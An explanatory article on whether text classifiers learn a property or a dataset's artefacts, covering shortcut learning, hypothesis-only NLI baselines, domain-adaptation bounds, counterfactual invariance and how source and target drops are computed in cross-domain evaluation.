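# Cross-domain versus in-domain testing: do language models learn a property or the artefacts of a dataset?

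## What is the difference between learning a property and learning a dataset?

Cross-domain testing is a way to check what a text classifier, a program that assigns labels to texts, has learned. The labels might be toxic or harmless for online comments, coherent or incoherent for essays, and argument or non-argument for single sentences. Researchers train the classifier on labelled texts from one source, then compare its score on unseen texts from that source with its score on texts from another. They compare the two because a classifier can score well on the first source by responding either to toxicity or coherence itself or to some accident of how people put that collection together.

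### How a model learns to label texts, and how researchers score it

Researchers now build most text classifiers on language models, which are neural networks that learn in stages. In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to predict the next word or a word that researchers have masked. In fine-tuning, it trains on a smaller set of labelled texts, and its weights change again until its output matches the labels. Prompting with examples, also called "few-shot" prompting, does not change the weights. The user puts a handful of labelled texts into the model's input, adds a new text and asks for its label. Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting both expose the model to a particular dataset, though not equally. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) expected domain shifts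 to affect prompted models less, because a few examples tie a model less closely to their source than thousands of training texts do.

To measure how well a classifier works, researchers usually divide the labelled texts at random. They train it on the larger part and test it on the rest (the held-out or test set), which it has not seen during training. Accuracy is the share of test texts that receive the right label. A useless classifier can have high accuracy. If 900 of 1,000 test comments are harmless, a program that always answers "harmless" is 90% accurate. The score from always giving the most common label is called the majority-class baseline, and a classifier has to exceed it to support any claim that it has learned something.

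F1 is less easy to fool. It combines precision (of the comments the classifier called toxic, the share that really are) with recall (of the toxic comments, the share it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "harmless" has an F1 of about 0.95 for harmless comments and 0 for toxic ones, so its macro F1 is about 0.47.

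### Property, artefact, shortcut, domain

A property is what the label is meant to name in text from any source, such as coherence, toxicity or being an argument. An artefact is a regularity that predicts the label in one dataset only because of how people collected or labelled the data. If all the toxic comments in a dataset came from a gaming forum and all the harmless ones from a cooking site, the names of games would be an artefact. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an artefact or on another cue that does not indicate the property in general.

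A domain is, loosely, a body of text with a common source, topic, genre or method of collection. Calderon and colleagues define it formally as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over texts X and labels Y. Under this definition, two domains differ if they contain different kinds of text, or if the same text would tend to get a different label in each.

Researchers use the word "domain" for quite different things. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, take a domain to be a set of documents on a common topic. They point out that other researchers routinely treat SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, as a single domain although its articles cover many topics. Calderon and colleagues divide the same dataset into six domains, including history, geography and science. *Can Humans Identify Domains?*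 (2024) lists genre, medium, style and topic among the senses in use, and notes that the term typically covers "any non-typological property that degrades model transferability", that is, anything other than a difference in language type that makes a model do worse. That last usage is close to circular, since a change that did not make a model do worse would not count as a change of domain.

This looseness matters because moving from history articles to geography articles within SQuAD changes the topic but not how the data was collected. An artefact of the collection method will therefore remain, and a model that depends on it will appear to have generalised.

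### Why a random split cannot expose an artefact

A random split is a good test for memorisation, because a model that has merely memorised its training texts will do badly on the held-out ones. But a model that relies on artefacts can still do well, because shuffling distributes them evenly between the training and test sets. Suppose that 60% of the texts with a certain label contain a telltale word and only 5% of the others do. After a random split, these proportions will be about the same in both sets, so a rule based on the word will work about as well in the test as it did in training. A larger test set would only measure the same inflated score more precisely.

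Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task using at least three rules, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work on test pictures with the same layout, so a high score there doesn't show which one the network learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. The researchers intended it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the right rule.

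The effect also appears outside toy examples. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) reports that random splits consistently over-estimated performance across a mixed set of language tasks, and did so somewhat more than the fixed "standard" splits that come with many datasets. It recommends collecting more diverse data with different biases or, failing that, splitting the data so that the training and test sets are as different as possible.

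### The case of natural language inference

The best-known example in language research is natural language inference (NLI). The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Because the label describes a relation between the two sentences, the hypothesis alone should provide little evidence about which label is correct.

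Two studies trained models on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, a simple classifier that looks only at single words and pairs of adjacent words. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, a large dataset with photo captions as premises, against a majority-class baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied genres, it reached 53.9% against 35.4%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network on ten datasets and beat the majority class on six. It reached 69.00% against 34.28% on the SNLI test set, and 55.52% against 35.45% on MultiNLI's development set (a second held-out portion). On one dataset, which other researchers had converted automatically from annotations made for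 a different task, the hypothesis-only model reached 86.57%, while the best published system, which had both sentences, reached 80.6%. On the remaining four datasets the model did no better than always giving the most common label, so the weakness is in particular datasets and not in the task.

The clues came from the way people had written the sentences. For SNLI, crowd workers saw a caption and had to write one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory sentence. They did this many times and fell into habits. To contradict a caption they often negated it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and its contradictory hypothesis says that she is *not* taking money for any of them. Workers also wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts nearly any activity. For a neutral sentence they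 added a purpose or a cause, and for an entailed one they made the caption vaguer, turning a dog into an animal. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The sample that workers saw had two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence, and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the words most typical of entailment. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral.

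World knowledge may explain part of this. Poliak and colleagues allow that a model might use it to judge a hypothesis. One of their datasets contains the sentence "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a well-informed reader would find plausible without a premise. But such knowledge does not explain why the word "nobody" should predict contradiction.

A hypothesis-only result shows that a clue is available, but not whether a model that sees both sentences relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues tested this next. They called a test example "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier had got it right and "hard" if not, then scored three strong NLI models on each group. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap of about 20 points suggests that the model used the clues heavily. It may have learned other things too,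 since 72.7% is still about twice what guessing would give. But 72.7% is not a clean measure of inference, because the researchers warn that hard examples may carry artefacts of their own and that some easy ones require real inference, such as knowing that a dog is an animal.

Another of their results, on MultiNLI's second test set, bears on the loose meaning of "domain". That set comes from genres absent from the training data, yet the hypothesis-only classifier scored 52.3% on it, only 1.6 points lower than on familiar genres. Crowd workers had still written the hypotheses to the same kind of instructions, and their writing habits carried over to the new genres.

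These scores come from older models that are far weaker than today's, but the method is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a hypothesis-only model built on a pretrained language model.

### Where the cross-dataset test came from

Researchers trained on one collection and tested on another before they worried about artefacts. For text, the practice began largely because companies wanted to sort reviews into positive and negative, and labelling new examples for each kind of product was expensive. *Customizing Sentiment Classifiers to New Domains* (Aue and Gamon, 2005) found that classifiers trained in one domain did not perform well in others, and compared four ways of adapting them. *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) presented a method for moving classifiers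 between types of product that cut the error due to the move by an average of 46% relative to an ordinary supervised classifier. It also identified a measure of similarity between domains that predicted how well a classifier would adapt.

*Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces* (Blitzer, Foster and Kakade, 2011) illustrates the reason for the failures with examples from Amazon reviews. People praise a book as "packed with fascinating info" and complain that its plot is "very predictable". They praise a kitchen appliance as "a breeze to clean up" and complain that it is "leaking on my countertop". A classifier trained only on book reviews has no evidence that "a breeze" is praise. These phrases are not artefacts, since each expresses approval or disapproval. The classifier fails because kitchen reviews express the same property in different words.

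Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to identify which of twelve image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, where chance is 8%, although the makers of most of these collections had aimed for variety. Even with pictures cropped to show only cars, a classifier could identify the source among five datasets 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. One collection favoured side views, and another favoured racing cars.

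Torralba and Efros then trained detectors for cars and for people on each of six datasets and tested every detector on all six. For finding images that contain a car, average precision (a score that rewards ranking the right images first) averaged 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different datasets. They suspected several causes, including collectors' preferences for certain kinds of scene, photographers' habits in framing objects, and differences in how labellers draw category boundaries. They thought the most neglected cause was the negative set, the examples that stand for everything outside the category. A classifier learns "car" only by contrast with the non-cars in its dataset, just as it learns "argument" only by contrast with the non-arguments.

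Neural networks can still tell newer, larger image datasets apart. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* repeated the naming game, in which a model identifies the dataset an image came from, with three large modern datasets. A neural network was right for 84.7% of unseen images, compared with a third for random guessing.

For NLI, *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) used cross-dataset testing to study artefacts, on the reasoning that models can score well by exploiting them when the test set resembles the training data. A year later, Geirhos and colleagues gathered such cases from vision, language and medicine under the name "shortcut learning". In one case, a system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the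 scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals. The sentiment researchers had asked how to make a classifier work on new products, whereas Geirhos and colleagues treated failure on new data as evidence of which rule the model had been following all along.

Language models pretrained on vast amounts of text can still learn the artefacts of a dataset. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of models already pretrained on three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), on simple facts such as which country a place belongs to. They gave each subject area its own sentence pattern, worded to carry no hint of the topic. The instruction-tuned models scored 0.92 to 0.94 on facts in the familiar pattern, but 0.40 to 0.51 when the same facts were put into a pattern from another subject area. On this second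 test, the model with 13 billion weights did no better than the one with a billion. The experiment shows that a pretrained model will pick up such a cue when fine-tuning offers it, but it doesn't show how often such cues occur in ordinary data, because the researchers planted this one on purpose.

### Two hypotheses

Suppose a language model is trained to separate arguments from other sentences in student essays, and it scores well on held-out sentences from the same dataset. It may have learned the property, in which case it responds to whatever makes a sentence an argument and would do so in a court ruling or a forum post too. Or it may have learned the dataset, and rely on cues such as the essay prompts, the typical length of the sentences marked as arguments, or the kind of sentence the collectors chose as non-arguments. A model can also do some of both, as the NLI models apparently did.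 Both explanations predict the same high score on the held-out essays. Their predictions can differ only on sentences that other people collected from other sources by other methods.

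## Why should a test on an unseen domain tell the two apart?

The case for testing on an unseen domain rests on three premises:

1. The property predicts the label in the source domain, where the model trains, and also in the target domain, where researchers test it.
2. The artefact predicts the label in the source domain but not in the target.
3. A model that relies on a feature keeps its accuracy where the feature still predicts the label, and loses accuracy where it does not.

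If all three hold, a model that relies on the artefact will do worse in the target domain and a model that relies on the property will not. In practice, researchers reason in the other direction, inferring from a drop that the model relies on an artefact, or from no drop that it learned the property. The three premises alone are not enough to justify this inference, because other things can produce the same scores.

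### A worked example

Suppose that half the sentences in a set of student essays are labelled as arguments, and that a model can use two yes-or-no features. The property feature is whether the sentence gives a reason for a claim. Reasons are sometimes hard to spot, so in every domain this feature agrees with the label 85% of the time. The other feature is a cue, whether the sentence is long, which agrees with the label 95% of the time in the essays.

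Training that minimises errors will favour length. If the two features' errors are independent, the features disagree on 18.5% of the essay sentences (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85), and length is right in 77% of those disagreements. So the most accurate rule for the essays is to use length alone.

Now test on forum posts, again with balanced labels. The scores depend on what happens to the cue there:

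| Test sentences | Model follows length | Model follows the property | Model follows each on a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays (source) | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Forum posts, length uninformative | 50% | 85% | 67.5% |
| Forum posts, length reversed | 5% | 85% | 45% |
| Forum posts, length as useful as in the essays | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Forum posts, length uninformative and 20% of labels flipped | 50% | 71% | 60.5% |

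The test works as intended in the second and third rows of scores. In the fourth, the length-only model transfers perfectly and beats the property-only model by ten points. In the last row, the forum's annotators flip a fifth of the labels independently of the model's errors. The property-only model then scores 0.85 × 0.8 (right answers with unflipped labels) plus 0.15 × 0.2 (wrong answers that match a flipped label), or 71%. It loses 14 points even though it doesn't use length.

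The size of a drop is also hard to interpret. If a model follows length on a random share w of sentences, and length agrees with the label at rate c in the target, the drop is w × (0.95 − c). The drop is 15 points for a model that always follows length if c is 0.80, and for one that follows it on only a third of sentences if c is 0.50. Both drops look much like that of the property-only model with the flipped labels.

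*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes an image experiment of this form, Colored MNIST, in which a network had to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time in every set. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. A network with ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network that saw the digits in grey scored 73.5% and 73.0%. Training scores alone would have favoured the first network, even though it did far worse on the test set. Since colour alone would have given 10% on the test set, the first network had presumably learned a little about shape too.

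*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the same task to two bits of input, one for shape and one for colour. When the colour is reversed, the ordinary model gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, as expected of a rule that always follows the stronger feature. But the designers of Colored MNIST reversed the cue on purpose, and nothing guarantees that a cue in one collection of real text will be reversed in another.

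### What else has to be true

The test can tell the two apart only if the cue's link to the label weakens enough in the new domain. If length still agreed with the label 90% of the time in the forum posts, the length-only model would lose five points and still beat the property-only model. The ranking reverses only once the cue's accuracy falls below 85%. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of domain to reveal reliance on spurious features, whose link to the label is unstable. They then audited leading benchmarks for cross-domain (or out-of-distribution) testing. In most of them, models that were more accurate in the source were also more accurate in the target. Better source scores should not have carried over so reliably if the models had relied on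 cues that stopped working in the target, so the researchers suspect that most of these benchmarks do not change the cues in a way that lowers accuracy.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simplified setting with normally distributed features and a label that depends linearly on some of them. They prove that if the spurious features shift with the label in the same way in every available domain, no amount of data from those domains can identify the stable part. Their analysis also predicts that a few diverse domains can be more informative than many similar ones.

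The test can tell the two apart only if the label means the same thing in both domains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, build this assumption into a causal model of image data. In their model, each input comes from core factors, which determine its label, and non-core factors such as background or style. The core factors determine the label in the same way in every domain, but their correlation with the non-core factors may vary. In text classification, this assumption can fail because two teams of annotators followed different guidelines.

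The target domain must also express the property in forms the model could have learned. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model transfers optimally if it uses only the core factors, has the lowest possible loss on the source domain, and meets no core factors in the target that were absent from the source. For a model trained on book reviews, a kitchen review that praises an appliance as "a breeze to clean up" fails the last condition. Such a model has learned part of the property, and whether that counts as a failure depends on how much one expected it to learn from the training data.

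A model can score lower on an unseen domain because that domain is harder. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which deals with systems that detect faked speech, distinguishes two causes of a drop. A change in the inputs, such as new recording conditions, degrades almost any model, even one that learned the right features. A shortcut fails only where it stops correlating with the label. For text, Calderon and colleagues found that a move to a harder domain could often explain a large drop.

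A change in label proportions can also lower the score. A model that correctly classifies 85% of arguments and 85% of non-arguments has an F1 for arguments of 0.85 when the labels are balanced. If only a tenth of the target sentences are arguments, the same model produces more false alarms than correct detections. Its precision falls to 0.39 and its F1 to 0.53, while its accuracy stays at 85%.

Finally, the target domain has to be new to the model. The pretraining data may include the test texts, or even their labels. This is called contamination, and it can produce a good score even when the fine-tuning data has no examples from that domain.

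| Result in the target | Possible cause | What the model may have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The property predicts the label and the artefact does not | The property |
| Pass | The artefact works in the target too | Only the artefact |
| Pass | Pretraining data included the test items | The answers to those items |
| Fail | The artefact no longer predicts the label | Mostly the artefact |
| Fail | Annotators apply the label differently | The property as the source defines it |
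| Fail | The property appears in unfamiliar forms | Part of the property |
| Fail | The texts are harder, or label proportions differ | Either one |

Premise 3 needs less defence than the others. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), about programs that choose the best algorithm for a given problem, contains a short proof of something close to it. The proof compares a model that gives a numerical output with a version whose output is averaged over the values of the spurious feature, holding the core features fixed. Suppose that in the new domain the spurious feature carries no further information about the label once the core features are known. The original model's mean squared error there then equals that of the averaged model plus the variation that the spurious feature causes in the output, so relying on the feature always adds error. Both errors are measured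 in the new domain, which might be easier than the original one, so the model won't necessarily do worse there than in its original domain.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how many errors a model can make in a new domain. Let H be a class of models, for instance all the classifiers that one type of network could become. For every model h in H with two possible outputs:

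target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d(source, target) + λ

The source error is the share of source texts that h gets wrong.

The divergence d measures how different the two domains are for models in H. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source texts and some fraction of target texts, and half of d is the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs. Computing d requires no labels, and researchers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. The worse the classifier does, the closer the domains are. With a finite sample of texts, the bound has an additional term that shrinks as the sample grows.

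The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H attains. If λ is large, no model in H does well in both domains, and training on the source alone is unlikely to produce a good model for the target.

The proof compares h with h*, the model that attains λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these limits gives the bound.

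The bound does not justify reading a high target error as a sign that h relied on an artefact. In the example of the essays and the forum where length is uninformative, let H contain only the length rule and the property rule. The two rules disagree on 18.5% of essay sentences and 50% of forum sentences, so ½ d is 0.315. The property rule has the lowest combined error, 0.15 + 0.15, so λ is 0.30. The bound for the length rule is then 0.05 + 0.315 + 0.30 = 0.665, and its true target error is 0.50. For the property rule, the bound is 0.765 and the true target error is 0.15. The property rule has the worse guarantee even though its error is the same in both domains, because d and λ are the same for every model in the class. The bound therefore ranks models by source error alone, which the shortcut lowers.

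Similarity between the domains does not guarantee transfer either. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give a counterexample on the number line in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source points lie between −1 and 0, and target points between 1 and 2. The upper half of the source and the lower half of the target have label 1. A rule that gives label 1 to everything between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes in either domain. Adding 1 to every source point and subtracting 1 from every target point makes both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1. No classifier can then tell them apart, so d is zero. But every point now has opposite labels in the two domains, so any rule is wrong about it in exactly one of them. The two errors therefore always sum to 1, and λ is 1.

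Calculating λ requires labels from the target domain, which people who want to adapt a model often lack. Ben-David and colleagues expected differences between the domains' labelling rules to be small in practice. One of their examples is a spam filter moved from one user's email to another's, where people mostly agree on what spam is. It is much less certain that annotators agree as well on what counts as an argument or a coherent text.

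### Which correlations are artefacts?

To apply premise 2, researchers must decide which of the features that predict a label are artefacts. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that every simple correlation between a single word and the label in a language-understanding task is spurious, because context can reverse what any word contributes. Eisenstein (2022) examines this proposal in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using a toy grammar that produces reviews such as "the pizza was amazing".

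Each sentence has a topic, pizza or sushi, and a sentiment. The grammar chooses pizza with praise and sushi with complaint with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and the two opposite pairings with probability (1 − α)/4 each. If the wording always matches the chosen topic and sentiment, a fraction (1 + α)/2 of the pizza sentences are positive. When α is 0.9, this fraction is 95%, so topic is a cue like sentence length in the essays. When α is 0, topic gives no information about sentiment, and when α is −0.9, the association is reversed.

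Eisenstein separates two ideas that discussions of "spurious" words tend to conflate. A word is informative if its presence changes the probability of the label. The label is counterfactually invariant to a word if replacing that word would not change the label. "Amazing" is informative, and so is "pizza" whenever α is not zero. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves a positive review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. A test based on correlation alone does not distinguish the two words.

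A word can also matter without being informative. Suppose that "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in positive and in negative reviews, so that "wasn't disappointing" occurs as often as "was delicious". Then neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, although changing either would flip it. Such balance is very unlikely in real text, so nearly every word will correlate with the label to some degree. Eisenstein concludes that efforts to remove artefacts should focus on features that are informative but can change without changing the label, and that identifying them takes knowledge of the task.

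Premise 2 has some support, because how often topics and sentiments occur together varies between domains, whereas the meanings of words are fairly stable. Reviewers in another domain might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint. The artefact is therefore likely to change between domains in general, but it may not change between a particular pair. For example, two datasets from the same city, where most people like pizza, could have the same α.

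Negation is hard to classify as either artefact or property. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that its correlation with contradiction in crowdsourced NLI data is absent from text produced under more natural conditions, and by that standard the correlation is an artefact. Yet adding "not" to a sentence can turn an entailment into a contradiction. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which do affect the label, are the more common case in language tasks. A good model should be sensitive to them, so it would be a mistake to demand invariance to them or to demand that they carry no information. A model that loses accuracy because "not" is a weaker sign of contradiction in the target domain had given too much weight to a word that is relevant to the property.

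### What does a model free of the cue look like?

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea of invariance to the model itself. A model is counterfactually invariant to a cue if its output for a text would be the same had the cue been different. Checking this directly requires pairs of texts that differ only in the cue, which are often hard to produce. But invariance also produces a statistical pattern in ordinary data, and that pattern depends on how the text and the label came about.

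In some tasks the label comes first and shapes the text, as when a customer settles on a star rating and then writes the review. An invariant model's output is then independent of the cue among texts with the same label, but not necessarily across all texts. The essays fit this case if we assume that writers first decide whether to argue. The property-only model labels 85% of true arguments as arguments, whether they are long or short. Across all sentences in the essays, however, it labels 81.5% of long ones and 18.5% of short ones as arguments, because most long sentences there are arguments. A researcher who saw only the overall figures might wrongly conclude that the model uses length.

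In other tasks the label is a response to the text, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful. Suppose December has more toy reviews and more generous readers, but the reviews are no better than usual. Toy reviews then get more helpful votes because of the season, and a model that judges only quality should call them helpful as often as other reviews. In this case, an invariant model's output is independent of the cue, which here is the toy topic, across all reviews. This independence holds if the correlation between the cue and the label comes from a shared cause like the season, but it can fail if the correlation comes from how collectors selected the reviews.

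It is not always obvious which case applies, since, as Eisenstein points out, one can often treat a text either as the effect of what its writer had in mind or as the cause of what an annotator decided. The choice matters in practice because a training penalty that enforces the wrong kind of independence would count against the property-only model in the essays even though that model is correct.

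Veitch and colleagues also prove a result about transfer between domains that have the same causal structure and label proportions but differ in how the cue is associated with the label. Under their conditions, the invariant model with the lowest error in the source domain also has the lowest error of any invariant model in the target domain. In their experiments on Amazon reviews, a model without an invariance constraint fell below chance as the association shifted. The theorem compares invariant models only with one another, so a model that uses the cue can still score higher than all of them when the target shares the cue.

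## How is the comparison run and scored?

Researchers seldom know in advance which cues a model might rely on, so they compare its scores on whole domains. Three designs are common, and those that need more labelled data let researchers check more of the competing explanations for a drop in score.

### Three designs

In the simplest design, researchers train a model on one source and test it, without further training, on one or more targets. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this for eight language-understanding tasks. They fine-tuned models on the training sets of GLUE, a standard collection of such tasks, and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. They used most of these datasets only for testing, so the study gives no score for models trained on them.

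With well-chosen test datasets, this design can also divide a drop in performance into parts. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual model on OLID, an English dataset of offensive posts, and tested it on MLMA, a hate speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. The drop from OLID to the English part of MLMA is the effect of changing the dataset, since the language stays the same. Any further drop in French or Arabic is the effect of changing the language. The dataset effect was much larger. However, the language effect also includes a change in label proportions, because inoffensive texts make up 11.8% of the English test texts, 20.4% of the French and 27.3% of the Arabic. Ren and colleagues consider this change more important than how closely related the languages are.

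If every domain has labelled training data, researchers can train a model on each domain and test it on all of them. With six domains, this gives a matrix of 36 scores, of which the 6 on the diagonal are in-domain and the other 30 are cross-domain. The matrix shows whether transfer works equally well in both directions, and often it doesn't. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports such a matrix for classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The classifier trained on general-knowledge questions scored 0.805 on general knowledge and 0.571 on legal questions. The one trained on legal questions scored 0.747 on legal questions and 0.607 on general knowledge.

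In the leave-one-domain-out design, researchers train on all the domains but one and test on the one left out. This is closer to what someone with several labelled datasets would do in practice, and an artefact found in only one of the training domains is less useful to the model. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to texts written by people and by 30 language models, across ten domains, or kinds of text. Its classifier, a simple linear model using 284 linguistic features, averaged a macro F1 of 0.903 when trained on the same domain as the test and 0.800 when trained on the others. The change varied widely by domain, with the score falling by 23.3 points on one set of stories and rising by 1.2 points on scientific writing.

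### Source drop, target drop and in-domain difference

Three scores describe a move from one domain to another. Let SS be the score of a model trained and tested on the source, TT the score of a model trained and tested on the target, and ST the score of a model trained on the source and tested on the target. Calderon and colleagues define three differences between them:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

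in-domain difference = SS − TT

Adding and subtracting TT in the first line gives SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT), so

source drop = target drop + in-domain difference

Most studies report only the source drop, since it needs no training data from the target. But it compares scores on two different test sets, one of which may be harder. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under real-world changes of domain, illustrates this with photographs of wheat fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded wheat heads are harder to detect, so scores may be lower in a densely planted region even for a model trained there. *WILDS* therefore recommends measuring the in-domain score on the target where possible, which amounts to measuring the target drop.

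In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so its source drop is 15 points in each case. Models trained on B and C score 80 and 70 on their own domains. On B, the model from A is 5 points worse than the model trained on B, and the other 10 points of the drop are the in-domain difference (90 minus 80). On C, it is 5 points better than the model trained on C, and the in-domain difference is 20 points.

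Each drop can be positive or negative, so there are four combinations. Calderon and colleagues name and illustrate them as follows:

| Move | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| A to C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 | Observed |
| C to A | 70 | 90 | 80 | −10 | 10 | Unobserved |
| B to A | 80 | 90 | 95 | −15 | −5 | No challenge |

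In the "classic" case, the model scores lower on the target than on the source, and lower than a model trained on the target, so it has failed to carry over something it would have learned from the target's training data. In the "observed" case, the score also falls, but training on the target would not have helped. In the "unobserved" case, the model scores higher on the target than on the source, but a model trained on the target scores 10 points higher still. A researcher who looked only at the source drop would miss this gap and conclude that the model had transferred perfectly.

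A negative target drop, where a model trained on another domain outscores one trained on the target, can be noise. Calderon and colleagues also suggest that the target domain can be too hard to learn from. For example, a model trained on graduate mathematics problems might learn almost nothing, while one trained on elementary problems could solve the easy questions in the graduate set.

Over a full matrix, the average source drop equals the average target drop, because each domain is the source as often as it is the target, so the differences between in-domain scores cancel. The example has two more moves, B to C with a cross-domain score of 65 and C to B with a score of 75. Both drops average 2.5 points over all six moves, but over only the three moves to a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop 1.7. A study that tests models only on difficult targets will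 therefore tend to find large source drops.

The target drop can misrepresent what a model learned, because the local model may be using artefacts too. In the earlier example of essays and forum posts, the property feature agreed with the label 85% of the time in both domains. Suppose the forum posts also contain a cue of their own that agrees with the label 95% of the time. A model trained on the forum posts would use that cue and score 95% there, while a model that had learned only the property from the essays would score 85% in both domains. The model trained on essays would have learned what the researchers wanted, and its source drop would be zero, but its target drop would be 10 points.

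The in-domain difference reflects shortcuts in the data as well as the difficulty of the target, so a target may look harder just because it offers fewer shortcuts. Suppose length predicts the label in the essays but no cue does so in the forum posts. A model that follows length scores 95% on the essays and 50% on the forum posts, where a model trained on forum posts scores 85%. The source drop of 45 points is the sum of a target drop of 35 and an in-domain difference of 10. Those 10 points come from the artefact in the essays, since arguments are no harder to recognise in the forum posts.

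### What Calderon and colleagues found

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for 21 models on seven tasks, covering more than 14,000 changes of domain. The models are now old, but few studies have measured both drops on this scale. Four of the tasks were sentiment analysis, NLI, question answering and aspect-based sentiment analysis. In the last of these, a model has to identify the things a review comments on, such as a laptop's battery, and classify each comment as favourable or not. The other three tasks were writing questions, summaries and titles.

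The results differed enormously between tasks. These are the F1 scores of RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned model with 355 million weights:

| Task | Average in-domain | Average cross-domain | Average drop | Largest source drop | Largest target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 82.01 | 81.72 | 0.29 | 6.01 | 2.53 |
| NLI | 89.29 | 87.81 | 1.48 | 4.83 | 2.89 |
| Sentiment analysis | 95.76 | 92.79 | 2.97 | 13.92 | 19.82 |
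| Aspect-based sentiment | 73.31 | 49.42 | 23.90 | 35.28 | 32.41 |

Harder targets cannot explain the average drop of 23.9 points, since in-domain differences cancel out over the matrix. Differences between the domains probably explain part of the contrast. All six question-answering domains are topics within SQuAD, so any artefact of its collection would be present in all of them. The aspect-based domains come from several datasets and cover different products and services. A model trained on restaurant reviews has seen little to suggest that "battery" is something people review, so it could miss the word without having relied on an artefact. The 0.29-point drop in question answering shows that the models coped with new topics, but it is weak evidence that they had learned to answer questions in general.

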